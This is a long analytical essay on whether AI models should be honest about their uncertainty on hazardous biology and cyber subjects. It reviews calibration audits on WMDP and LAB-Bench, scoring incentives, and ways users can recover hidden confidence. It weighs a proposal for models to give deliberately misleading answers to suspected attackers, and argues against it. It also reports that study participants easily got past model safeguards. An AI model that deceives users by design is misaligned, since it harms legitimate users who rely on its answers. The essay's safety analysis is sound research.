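Users have to judge a model's confidence labels as well as its answers. In the Hear This Idea interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a nuclear-weapons expert who asked ChatGPT about himself and got a convincing account that included invented quotations and testimony to Congress he had never given. He could spot the inventions because he knew the truth. Users who cannot evaluate what a tool produces may follow it and waste all their resources, which she considers in some ways good for non-proliferation. Chan and colleagues expect that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers.

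Novices also have trouble checking whether the confidence labels are accurate, because grading a sample requires the right answers to comparable questions. The labels don't indicate whether the user asked the right question. A correct and accurately labeled answer may be useless, and a project can fail because of a problem nobody thought to ask about.

However, applying a filter takes no expertise, because a program can do it once somebody has set the threshold. *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, turns the probability of an answer into a yes-or-no verdict using a threshold chosen on a separate set of questions. Choosing the threshold requires questions with known answers but not the ability to answer them, because anyone can compare an answer with an answer key. One competent person could set it for many users who know nothing about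 the subject.

Automatic corrections can also repair bad labels. Ni and colleagues cut average confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254, and ECE from 0.356 to 0.050, by adding information about how well known each answer was. But this correction may strengthen the objection that confident answers are the public ones, because a filter that favors well-known answers will tend to discard rare facts, including those the model gets right.

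Choosing a threshold remains difficult. Public exam questions are easy to obtain, but they probably cover better-documented material than a specialised project requires, so a threshold set using them might let through too many errors.

An experiment could give novices the same answers with and without confidence labels, ask which ones they would act on, and compare their choices with those of a fixed rule that accepts answers above a confidence threshold. If the novices misread the labels but the rule selected correct answers, their lack of expertise would offer little protection, since a program could apply the rule for them. If a threshold chosen on public questions failed on specialised ones, the objection would hold for most novices, because they lack the reliable answers to specialised questions needed to set a better threshold.

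## The case for keeping models honest about uncertainty

Patients, tenants and small-business owners, like attackers, ask models about subjects they know little about and cannot check the answers. They depend on whatever signs the model gives of its own reliability. This is the main reason developers should treat calibration as a safety property and keep it even if it helps some malicious users.

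*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example in which someone hurt in an accident asks how long they have to file a complaint and is confidently told they have a year. If the real deadline is shorter, they may lose the claim, whereas "I don't know" would have prompted them to look it up. In medicine, *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* warns that models can express high confidence even in nonsense. Neither source measures how often such mistakes hurt anyone. But labels like Model B's are as useful to a doctor as to an attacker who faces the same balance of gains and losses.

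People who defend against weapons and cyberattacks also need confidence labels, and their questions overlap most with an attacker's. Researchers developing treatments for a dangerous infection, for example, have to ask how the infection works. The conflict barely arises on most other subjects, because a model's honesty about how sure it is of a filing deadline doesn't help anyone plan an attack. The dispute is therefore about hazardous subjects and gives no reason to leave models overconfident in general.

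### Why training rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models guess because the usual tests reward it. The *Nature* article is the peer-reviewed version of the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess has some chance of earning the point, so a model never gains by abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks the preprint examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth used a ten-point scale, on which "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer containing a fabrication. Developers use such scores to choose data, algorithms and model versions, which favours models that guess.

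A post by OpenAI, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. o4-mini was slightly more accurate across all the questions, but when the models did answer, GPT-5-thinking-mini was right 46% of the time and o4-mini 24%.

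Human raters add to the problem. Developers often train a model using rewards from a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. This fits an OpenAI result, reproduced in the preprint, that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

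Better incentives may not remove every error. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. That paper concludes that, if the proof is right, developers should aim to manage and disclose errors rather than eliminate them. The preprint disputes that hallucination is inevitable, because a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. That system avoids errors only by abstaining, so on either view a model needs a way to indicate what it doesn't know.

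### The arithmetic of a confidence target

Kalai and his co-authors propose to state a confidence target, t, in the test question itself. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If an answer has probability p of being right:

- expected score = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p − t, so answering beats abstaining exactly when p > t. This is the earlier rule for when to act on an answer, p > L / (1 + L), with the loss L set to t/(1 − t).

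| Confidence target (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The first row is ordinary accuracy scoring, under which a model should always guess. At a target of 75%, a model that is 60% confident should abstain and one that is 80% confident should answer. (The preprint gives the penalty at 75% as 2, which is a slip.)

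Even a small penalty for wrong answers reverses the SimpleQA ranking, with GPT-5-thinking-mini scoring higher than o4-mini at any confidence target above about 4%. If a wrong answer loses one point, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −51. Both scores are below the zero a model would get by declining every question, but neither model was told about the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state it, so that the same model can guess when errors aren't penalized and hold back when they are. They report that GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini when the scoring was stated.

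The preprint calls the desired behaviour "behavioural calibration", meaning that a model given any confidence target answers only when it is at least that confident, and otherwise abstains. An auditor can test this by changing the target and comparing accuracy and error rates, without asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage. But any user could also adjust the target to filter the model's answers, and someone who could tolerate very few errors could set it high.

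Current models respond to stated payoffs, though imperfectly. Zong and colleagues told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining earned 0.4, which makes answering worthwhile above 70% confidence. On PopQA, a test that emphasises rare facts, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions under this scoring, and its error rate on the answers it gave fell from 53% to 36%. Telling it to say "I don't know" when uncertain lowered the error rate further, to 22%, but it answered only 29% of the questions. A small Llama model given the same instruction answered almost none.

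Training has been harder to get right. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model with penalties for errors. In their earlier runs, this had worked much better than rewarding right answers alone, at least on a score that penalises errors, but none of the refinements they then tried gave a consistent gain. They trace one obstacle to the training method, which compares several sampled replies to the same question. If every reply attempts an answer, changing the target shifts all their rewards equally and the comparison cancels the shift, so the model learns nothing from the change.

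A separate selector, a copy of the model trained to judge whether an answer is right, worked better than filtering by the original model's confidence. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the confidence filter kept 20% of answers, of which 23% were wrong. The selector kept 31%, of which 14.5% were wrong.

### Three policies for hazardous subjects

Suppose developers do make models honest about uncertainty in general. On hazardous subjects they could follow one of three policies:

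1. **Keep calibration and restrict access.** The model reports its confidence honestly wherever it answers, and refusals or checks on users decide who gets an answer.
2. **Hide or coarsen confidence.** The model answers but gives no percentages, or only vague ones.
3. **Give plausible but wrong answers.** The model appears to help and misleads the user.

Restricting access keeps refusal separate from abstention. A researcher with permission gets Model B with its marks, and someone the model refuses knows they were refused and can apply for access or ask a colleague. But an attacker who gets through also gets Model B. In the novice study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty in overcoming safeguards. This is a serious objection to relying on those models' refusals. It matters less for schemes that vet people before giving them access,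 which the study did not test.

Hiding confidence makes Model B as hard to filter as Model A. Blackwell's theorem implies that this can't help any rational user, whether an attacker, a doctor or a defender. The policy is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm from a few malicious users than it causes everyone else. That is possible if one successful attack would be catastrophic, but only if attackers can't recover the hidden confidence information.

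### Misleading answers as a deterrent

Scale AI's suggestion that wrong answers may deter better than refusals comes from a study by Zhang and colleagues, whose team also included researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They make the claim more firmly in their paper, calling refusals "often less effective" than plausible but incorrect or misleading information. They argue that a misleading answer can make users more confident while sending them down a dead end. They present this as an observation, but the paper's main text reports no experiment comparing refusals with misleading answers.

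A model's made-up answers could plausibly hinder an isolated novice who relies on that model alone and cannot recognise them as false. But making models less honest about uncertainty would mostly harm other people.

Most people who ask about a sensitive subject have good reasons. Suppose 10,000 people ask such questions and ten are malicious. A filter catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. If the model gives misleading answers to everyone flagged, it misleads nine attackers and about 100 legitimate users. If it refused instead, those 100 would at least know they had no answer. Some of them may work with dangerous materials, where a false answer could cause an accident. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn of harm from well-intentioned people who are not careful enough, and misleading answers could increase that risk.

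The policy also reduces trust in honest answers, because users cannot tell which questions count as sensitive. Model B's marked answers are right 96% of the time. If a user thinks there is a 5% chance that a marked answer is deliberately false, their confidence in it should fall to about 91%. Someone who needs 95% confidence, such as a doctor choosing a treatment, can then no longer act on any of these answers.

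The policy also conflicts with the standards that developers set for their models. OpenAI's specification for model behaviour, as Kalai and colleagues summarise it, ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Zong and colleagues' prompts include principles that begin with telling the truth and draw on the philosopher Timothy Williamson's rule that one should assert only what one knows. A refusal breaks none of these standards. A defender of the policy could reply that lying to a would-be murderer is sometimes right, but that exception is most persuasive when the speaker knows who is asking, and a model usually doesn't.

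Finally, users can compare sources. Zhang and colleagues gave participants several models, and about half of the participants expressed uncertainty when comparing the models' answers. When two models disagree, a third model or a textbook may show which is wrong. To keep users from detecting false answers this way, developers would have to agree on the same falsehoods and extend the agreement to models that anyone can download. Once a user notices the deception, it works no better than a refusal. It may work worse on a yes-or-no question, because a user who knows that one answer is false also knows the true one.

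### Whether hidden confidence stays hidden

A model that hides its confidence must also hide its ignorance, which makes the policy less honest than it seems. If the model still says "I don't know" when it has no answer, the user learns which of its other answers are more reliable. If it guesses in its usual tone, it tells users confident falsehoods, and the policy starts to resemble deliberate deception. Refusing every question on the subject would avoid both problems, but hiding confidence would then serve no purpose because the model would give no answers.

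Withholding one measure of a model's confidence also leaves others available. Developers can withhold the probabilities that a model assigns to its words, and GPT-5 mini did not provide them in the tests by Zong and colleagues. Keeping only the answers with the highest stated confidence still cut its error rate from 53% to 32%, with 56% of the questions answered. A developer could suppress stated confidence too, but differences between repeated answers could still indicate uncertainty. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that a model without the relevant knowledge may give incompatible answers to the same question. One model can also judge another's answers, as in earlier work that Terven and colleagues cite.

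These substitutes are imperfect. Terven and colleagues note that checking whether answers agree misses errors that a model repeats. Their selector, trained and calibrated on TriviaQA, did much worse on NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions. On NQ-Open, 43% of the answers it kept were graded wrong, although the automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their wording. When errors were penalised, the selector scored worse than it would have by declining every question. This supports the earlier doubt about whether a threshold set on public questions would work for a specialised subject.

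Hiding a model's confidence can therefore make filtering slower and less reliable, which may be enough to stop an attacker with little skill or patience. An organised group can put more work into recovering that confidence information, but a doctor who asks one question and has ten minutes to act on the reply is unlikely to try.

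## Whether confidence tracks correctness on hazardous-knowledge tests

Hiding a model's confidence can protect people only if that confidence indicates which of its answers on hazardous subjects are correct. The most direct published test is the audit by Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, who gave one commercial model 6,020 multiple-choice questions in September 2026 and checked whether it was less confident when it was wrong. About three-quarters of the questions came from WMDP or a reworded version of its biology part. The rest came from six parts of LAB-Bench, which tests ordinary laboratory science.

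The model, JEV, takes a question with a list of possible answers and returns a probability for each in a single step, without writing any text. This makes it very cheap to run, and the 19,060 calls in the main study cost $0.57. A leading generative model that reasoned briefly before each answer would have cost about $421 at list prices. JEV's design also makes it an odd stand-in for the models that worry biosecurity researchers, because somebody with an open question and no list of candidate answers cannot use it.

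In the audit, JEV's confidence is the highest probability it assigns to any option. JEV also returns a number called "confidence", which is that probability rescaled so that 0 means an even spread across the options and 1 means certainty. If JEV splits its probability equally between two of four options, the highest probability is 50% but the "confidence" is 0.33. Treating the "confidence" number as the probability of being right raises the ECE from 0.034 to 0.091. But the AUROC changes by at most 0.006, so a user who made this mistake could still rank the answers by how likely they are to be right about equally well.

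### Why the pooled figures flatter the model

Across all questions, JEV had an ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.820. On each of the ten tests, ECE ranged from 0.033 to 0.193 and AUROC from 0.62 to 0.86.

Pooling questions from different subjects can inflate AUROC. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right in an easy subject and 40 of 100 in a hard one, and states 90% confidence on every easy question and 40% on every hard one. Within each subject, right and wrong answers have the same confidence, so AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the subjects raises it to 0.77, even though the model's confidence reflects only which subject is harder, because most pairs now compare a right answer in the easy subject with a wrong one in the hard subject.

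Pooling lowers ECE when underconfidence in one subject cancels overconfidence in another. If answers given at 70% confidence are right 80% of the time in one subject and 60% in another, an equal mix of the two looks perfectly calibrated. Averaging JEV's ten separate ECEs, weighted by number of questions, gives about 0.056 instead of the pooled 0.034. Some of that difference is noise, since small tests inflate ECE. SuppQA, the part of LAB-Bench with the worst ECE (0.193), has only 82 questions, and even a perfectly calibrated model might score around 0.1 by chance on a test that small.

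### Discarding the least confident answers

Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares then discarded the least confident 40% of answers in each test. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their published percentages. Discarding answers at random would remove 40% of the errors and 40% of the right answers.

| Test | Questions | AUROC | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, kept answers | Errors discarded | Right answers discarded |
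|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 0.855 | 85.2% | 97.1% | 88% | 32% |
| WMDP-Bio, reworded | 811 | 0.823 | 80.1% | 93.8% | 81% | 30% |
| WMDP-Chem | 408 | 0.824 | 73.0% | 89.8% | 77% | 26% |
| WMDP-Cyber | 1,987 | 0.774 | 63.4% | 78.9% | 65% | 25% |
| SeqQA | 600 | 0.861 | 61.8% | 82.5% | 72% | 20% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 0.620 | 53.7% | 60.0% | 48% | 33% |
| CloningScenarios | 32 | 0.671 | 46.9% | 57.9% | 53% | 27% |
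| LitQA2 | 199 | 0.656 | 40.2% | 47.9% | 48% | 29% |
| DbQA | 520 | 0.653 | 39.8% | 46.8% | 47% | 29% |
| SuppQA | 82 | 0.709 | 36.6% | 42.9% | 46% | 30% |

On WMDP-Bio, JEV got about 1,085 questions right and 188 wrong. After filtering, about 742 right answers and 22 wrong ones remained. The error rate fell from about one in seven to one in 34, but filtering also removed about a third of the right answers.

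WMDP-Cyber is a better comparison for the invented Model B, because JEV's overall accuracy there was close to Model B's 60%. Model B's marked half was 96% right, but JEV's most confident 60% of answers were only 78.9% right. Keeping only answers with at least 90% confidence leaves 550 of the 1,987, of which 7.5% are wrong. As the argument about hazard predicts, this subset is much more dependable than JEV's answers overall, but it is smaller and less accurate than Model B's.

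Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares make no claim about hazard, and their results do not directly support one. A filter can work well on WMDP and still keep only facts that are easy to find. Li and colleagues write that the biology questions about the practical stage of development mostly cover knowledge that a person with little skill could easily get from ordinary online sources. Some questions may also have been in JEV's training data, since WMDP has been public since 2024. Rewording the biology questions lowered accuracy by five points and raised the error rate among answers with at least 90% confidence from 3.9% to 6.3%. Either memorised wording or the loss of accidental clues in the original wording could explain the drop in accuracy.

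### Literature, protocols and recall

Filtering did much less on most of the practical tasks. On ProtocolQA, it raised accuracy only from 53.7% to 60.0%, although a perfect ranking would have reached 89%. It discarded 48% of the errors, not much more than the 40% that random filtering would remove. On some other tests, low overall accuracy partly explains the weak results. JEV got only 39.8% of the DbQA questions right, so even a perfect ranking could not have raised accuracy on the kept 60% above about 66%.

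Results are more mixed at a strict threshold. On LitQA2, 21 answers had at least 90% confidence, and eight of them (38.1%) were wrong. The sample is small, but even the low end of the 95% interval, 21%, is about twice the 10% error rate that 90% confidence allows. On ProtocolQA, only about 13 of 108 answers passed the same threshold, and one was wrong. On DbQA, about 22 of 520 passed, and two were wrong. High confidence was therefore somewhat useful on ProtocolQA, but it left a user with very few answers, and one error in 13 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 1% to 33%.

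The audit doesn't test why the tasks differ, but their content suggests some reasons. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) describes LitQA2 as a test of retrieving literature and understanding recent biomedical findings, and DbQA as a test of querying biological databases. JEV cannot look anything up. If the relevant paper or database entry wasn't in its training data, its probabilities can reflect only how plausible each option looks, and writers of multiple-choice tests usually try to make the wrong options plausible. WMDP contains more established knowledge. A model tends to put most of its probability on the right option when it has learned the fact, and to spread its probability across the options when it hasn't.

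Research on simple factual recall gives this explanation some support. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested models of up to 12 billion parameters on facts such as where a person died, chosen to be common enough to appear in training data. Most models were overconfident when their confidence was measured from a single wording of the question. Averaging over five wordings corrected much of this, and reduced a variant of ECE from 0.086 to 0.048 for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The models' confidence therefore contained information about correctness on well-documented facts.

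Confidence can stop tracking correctness when nobody has written down the answer to a question. *SciPredict AI Research Scientist* tested whether frontier models could predict the results of experiments. They were right 14–26% of the time, and about 20% of the time even when they reported very high confidence and judged the outcome highly predictable.

ProtocolQA falls between these cases. It tests whether a model can understand a laboratory procedure and find what is wrong with it, so having read many similar procedures helps only to a degree. *BioProBench* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), a separate study of protocol questions, found that models did best at identifying the operation to perform and worse on numerical details. A wrong number in a familiar procedure looks much like the right one, which may be why confidence is a poor guide to correctness on those details.

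SeqQA does not fit a simple division between recall and practical work. Its questions involve ordinary sequence analysis, such as calculating the proportion of certain bases, yet it had the highest AUROC of the ten tests, and all of the roughly 70 answers given with at least 90% confidence were correct. Confidence may track correctness wherever a model has either the answer or a dependable way to reach it. A less favourable explanation is the pooling effect within a single test: SeqQA combines several kinds of task, with between two and five options per question, so JEV could achieve a high AUROC partly by recognising the easy kinds.

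A similar difference in content may explain why confidence tracked correctness less well on WMDP-Cyber than on WMDP-Bio. According to Li and colleagues, the cybersecurity questions test reasoning about program code and interpreting data files as well as factual knowledge. Results from the small tests deserve more caution than either WMDP result. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for ProtocolQA's AUROC is about 0.51 to 0.73, so confidence on that test could be anywhere from almost useless to moderately informative about correctness.

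### Reordered options and thresholds that do not transfer

A dependable answer shouldn't change when the options are reordered. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares gave JEV each WMDP-Bio and WMDP-Cyber question with the options in four different orders. Overall accuracy varied by only 1.3 percentage points on WMDP-Bio and 0.8 on WMDP-Cyber, but JEV changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the biology questions and 37.4% of the cybersecurity questions.

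Some of these changes were unrelated to order, because JEV can give different answers to identical requests. When the researchers repeated each WMDP-Cyber question four times unchanged, 9.2% of the answers varied. That leaves about 28 percentage points attributable to order.

JEV tended to choose the first option when its confidence was low. On WMDP-Cyber questions where its confidence was below 50%, it chose the first option 42.5% of the time, although that option was right only 21.8% of the time. The tendency disappeared at 90% confidence or more, so it mostly affects answers that a strict filter would discard anyway. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found a worse version of the problem in Jais, an Arabic-English model whose confidence reflected a strong preference for particular answer letters and separated right answers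 from wrong ones poorly. Qwen's confidence worked well on the English questions. The paper recommends reporting discrimination alongside calibration error.

A change in a model's answer when the options are reordered can signal an error. In the original order, JEV got 62.5% of the WMDP-Cyber questions wrong where reordering changed its answer, compared with 21.3% where its answer stayed the same. This does not show that sensitivity to order causes errors. The gap was even larger for a simulated model with the same accuracy and stability but no preference for any position, simply because each question has only one right answer and several wrong ones.

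Averaging JEV's probabilities over the four orders raised its WMDP-Cyber accuracy from 63.3% to 67.1%, while averaging four identical requests added only half a point. Averaging over the orders for only the 40% of questions where JEV was least confident achieved nearly the whole gain, with 2.2 calls per question instead of four. On WMDP-Bio, where the answers were already stable, averaging produced no clear gain. A score from a single attempt can therefore slightly understate what a model can do, even when no answers are discarded.

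Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares warn that a threshold set on one dataset may not work on another. With a 90% threshold, the error rate was 3.9% on WMDP-Bio and 7.5% on WMDP-Cyber, a difference too large to attribute to chance. On LitQA2 the error rate was ten times that on WMDP-Bio, though this was based on only 21 answers.

A strict confidence threshold can fail even on the questions used to set it. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tested signals based on entropy, which measures how spread out a model's probabilities or sampled answers are. With Ministral 8B, a small generative model, on BioASQ's biomedical questions, thresholds tuned to a low error rate accepted far more wrong answers than intended. The signal could not separate right from wrong among the model's most confident answers. Adding a small component trained to predict correctness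 brought the error rate closer to the target. A good AUROC over all answers is therefore weak evidence that a model would help with a project that one error would ruin.

### Frontier generative models

A limited literature search, which left out system cards, found no comparable audit of a generative model from 2025 or 2026 on WMDP or the Virology Capabilities Test. Zhang and colleagues measured calibration on biosecurity tests, but for the people using the models.

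Accuracy scores are much easier to find. SecureBio, which developed the virology test, assessed a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The model scored 52.0% on the virology test and 64.7% on a related test of practical laboratory knowledge, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and outperformed every expert who had taken either test. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the pathogen test questions they answered, but Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the test's questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Their scores resemble selective accuracy because they leave out some questions. However, the models left out questions they judged harmful, so the scores don't show how well their confidence would have separated right answers from wrong ones.

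*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports scores between 48.3% and 61% for 13 models on the pathogen test. The top five are separated by one percentage point, almost as closely matched as Models A and B. Their accuracy cannot show whether any of them is more like B.

SecureBio's experts also spent about 22 hours in open conversation with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. Unlike earlier models such as OpenAI's o3, both volunteered the limits of their knowledge, with remarks like "I don't want to guess". But the later version sometimes misread a scientific paper and defended the misreading until an expert pointed out the mistake. This fits the confident errors on LitQA2, although SecureBio did not count how often either behaviour occurred.

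The nearest figures for generative models come from Liu and colleagues, who asked ten models about ordinary laboratory protocols and had each state its confidence as a percentage. They scored the replies with the Brier score, which *Memory Is Not Always Needed* (2026) defines for the same test. An outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a lower score is better:

- Brier score = sum over answers of (stated confidence − outcome)² / N

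The ten models, all now old, answered 58–70% of the questions correctly and had Brier scores from 0.19 to 0.34. A model that always gave its average accuracy as its confidence, as Model A does, would score accuracy × (1 − accuracy), or 0.24 at 60% accuracy. Six of the ten scored worse than they would have with this method. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 0.19, compared with the 0.21 it would have scored with this method.

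Confidence can still be useful for filtering when a model's Brier score is poor, because the score penalises bad calibration as well as bad ranking. The overconfident version of Model B, which states 99% on its marked answers and 85% on the others, has a Brier score of 0.30, worse than Model A's 0.24. Yet Model B's labels let a user discard most of the errors, and Model A's do not. The six models could therefore still have ranked their answers fairly well.

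Liu and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 108 protocol questions from LAB-Bench, apparently the same ones that JEV later answered. Gemini was more accurate than JEV, at about 61%, but its Brier score was 0.34, much worse than the 0.24 it would have got by always stating 61% confidence. It had scored 0.19 on the other protocol questions. Access to a library of protocols raised its accuracy on the LAB-Bench questions only to 64% and improved its Brier score to 0.30. So how well a model's confidence tracks correctness can differ even between two sets of questions on the same kind of task.

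Most of these tests are multiple-choice, but real users rarely have a list of answers to choose from. Laurent and colleagues report that accuracy was 26% to 46% lower on LABBench2, which has open answers and more realistic tasks, than on the original LAB-Bench. The effect on confidence is harder to predict, but Kissling and colleagues found that calibration improved as the number of options grew. Four-option tests may therefore understate how well confidence tracks correctness on open questions, even if they overstate accuracy.

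*ConfidenceBench* shows that measuring stated confidence in frontier models is fairly easy. It put 200 harmless questions to each of 15 models three times, without access to any model's internal probabilities. Brier scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367, and five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from random guesses at 25% confidence. Researchers could run the same procedure on WMDP, but they would have to change how it scores refusals. *ConfidenceBench* treats an explicit refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, so a model that knew a hazardous answer and withheld it would look like one that didn't know.

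## Confidence that users can estimate for themselves

Even if a developer withholds confidence scores, users still see the model's answers and can compare them with one another. Whether withholding the scores hides the model's confidence depends on how much of it users can recover from the text. Researchers have published many methods for estimating a model's confidence, mostly to catch errors in ordinary use, and these fall into four main families. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

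| Source of the estimate | What the user needs | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's text | One reply |
| Token probabilities | The probability the model gave each token | One reply, or two if the model also checks its answer |
| Agreement among repeated answers | The model's text | Several replies |
| Agreement among different models | Text from two or more models | Several replies |

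Hiding token probabilities blocks only the methods that use them. The other three families work from text alone, and their usefulness depends on how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Stated confidence

Asking a model how confident it is should work if its internal processing reflects whether it has learned the fact and training has taught it to put that into words. It does not work for the on-device model in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, which states about 99% confidence on nearly everything. That stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.47, where 0.5 is chance. Three other small models in the same audit scored 0.47, 0.50 and 0.52. The audit also tested a classifier trained on fifteen features that a user could read from a single answer, including length, hedging and stated confidence. Among the on-device model's confident answers,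 the classifier told right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.55.

Some commercial models give more useful confidence scores. When Zong and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on rare facts, it got 44% of questions wrong. Keeping only the 71% of answers with the highest stated confidence cut the error rate to 33%. This filter removed 48% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones, a real improvement but far from the performance of the hypothetical Model B.

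### Token probabilities

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and choosing among the likely ones. A fact it has learned should therefore get a higher probability than a guess. To score an answer of L tokens, a user adds the logarithms of the token probabilities, and may divide by L so that long answers don't score badly just for being long:

- total score = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L
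- average score = total score / L

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared both scores with self-verification. In self-verification, the model sees its own answer and judges whether it is right, and the confidence score is the probability it gives to the word "True". The tests were ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The table gives results for Qwen-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Coverage at 10% error is the largest share of answers a user could keep with no more than 10% of the kept answers wrong.

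| Signal | ARC-Challenge, AUROC | ARC-Challenge, coverage at 10% error | TruthfulQA, AUROC | TruthfulQA, coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.555 | 0.009 | 0.593 | 0.004 |
| Total score | 0.753 | 0.334 | 0.742 | 0.118 |
| Self-verification | 0.886 | 0.463 | 0.667 | 0.003 |

On ARC-Challenge, self-verification raised coverage at 10% error to 0.463, from 0.009 with the average score. The average score was a weak baseline, though, since the total score reached 0.334 without a second question. This comparison is slightly inexact because the total score sometimes picks a different answer. On TruthfulQA, self-verification improved AUROC modestly over the average score but did worse than the total score, and it did not help a user who could tolerate only 10% errors. Phalod's tentative explanation is that a model may detect an error in its reasoning but not a fluent falsehood.

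Self-verification made confidence estimates worse for some models. On TruthfulQA, it lowered AUROC from 0.614 to 0.494 for an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 0.562 to 0.363 for a very small Llama variant. For a smaller Qwen model, rewording the verification question raised AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620.

Token probabilities also depend on wording. If a model can express the same fact in many ways, the probability is split among them, so a correct answer can score low. This may be one reason stated confidence did slightly better than token probability for the small Llama model that Zong and colleagues tested. At 45% coverage, filtering by stated confidence cut the model's error rate from 68% to 57%, compared with about 60% for token probability.

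### Agreement among repeated answers

Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If a model has learned a fact, most of its answers should contain it, and if it is guessing, they should scatter. The simplest measure is the share of answers that match the most common one. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, first groups the answers by meaning, so that different wordings of one fact count as agreement:

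- semantic entropy = − sum over groups of (share of answers in group × log of that share)

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30.

Agreement among repeated answers helped predict whether the on-device model was right, even though its stated confidence was useless. With five answers per question, AUROC was 0.749 on trivia and 0.789 on arithmetic word problems. On a set of 103 factual questions, the model alone got 44 right and 59 wrong. Abstaining when its answers disagreed cut the wrong answers to 5, but it also cut the right answers to 24 and took five times the computation. Accuracy on the 29 questions it answered was 83%.

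In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of outside filter with a model that its developers had trained to abstain. They used three open models of seven or eight billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, and made every method withhold the same number of answers. Of the withheld answers, 59.5% were wrong when they filtered by average token probability, 84.6% when they filtered by semantic entropy, and 84.3% when they used a model trained to abstain. The trained model still made fewer errors overall, mainly because the training also improved its answers.

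If this result holds for larger models and harder subjects, a developer who decides not to teach a model to abstain denies users very little, because they can identify likely errors about as well by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers.

Agreement is much less informative on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers to each question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was only 0.20 to 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ranking. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini got 28% of its high-agreement answers wrong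 when told to reason step by step.

A small check on models newer than GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025, found a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 88% of 48 questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The corresponding error rate for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 20%. Ding also compared agreement, stated confidence and self-verification on 50 questions. All three were weak, and the sample was too small to show which was best.

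Rewording a question is another way to get several answers. For Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models Kissling and colleagues tested, averaging the probabilities over five wordings gave a Brier score of 0.095 (lower is better), while counting how many of the five led to the same answer gave 0.153. A user who sees only text can count answers but can't average probabilities, and so loses some of the benefit.

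### Agreement among different models

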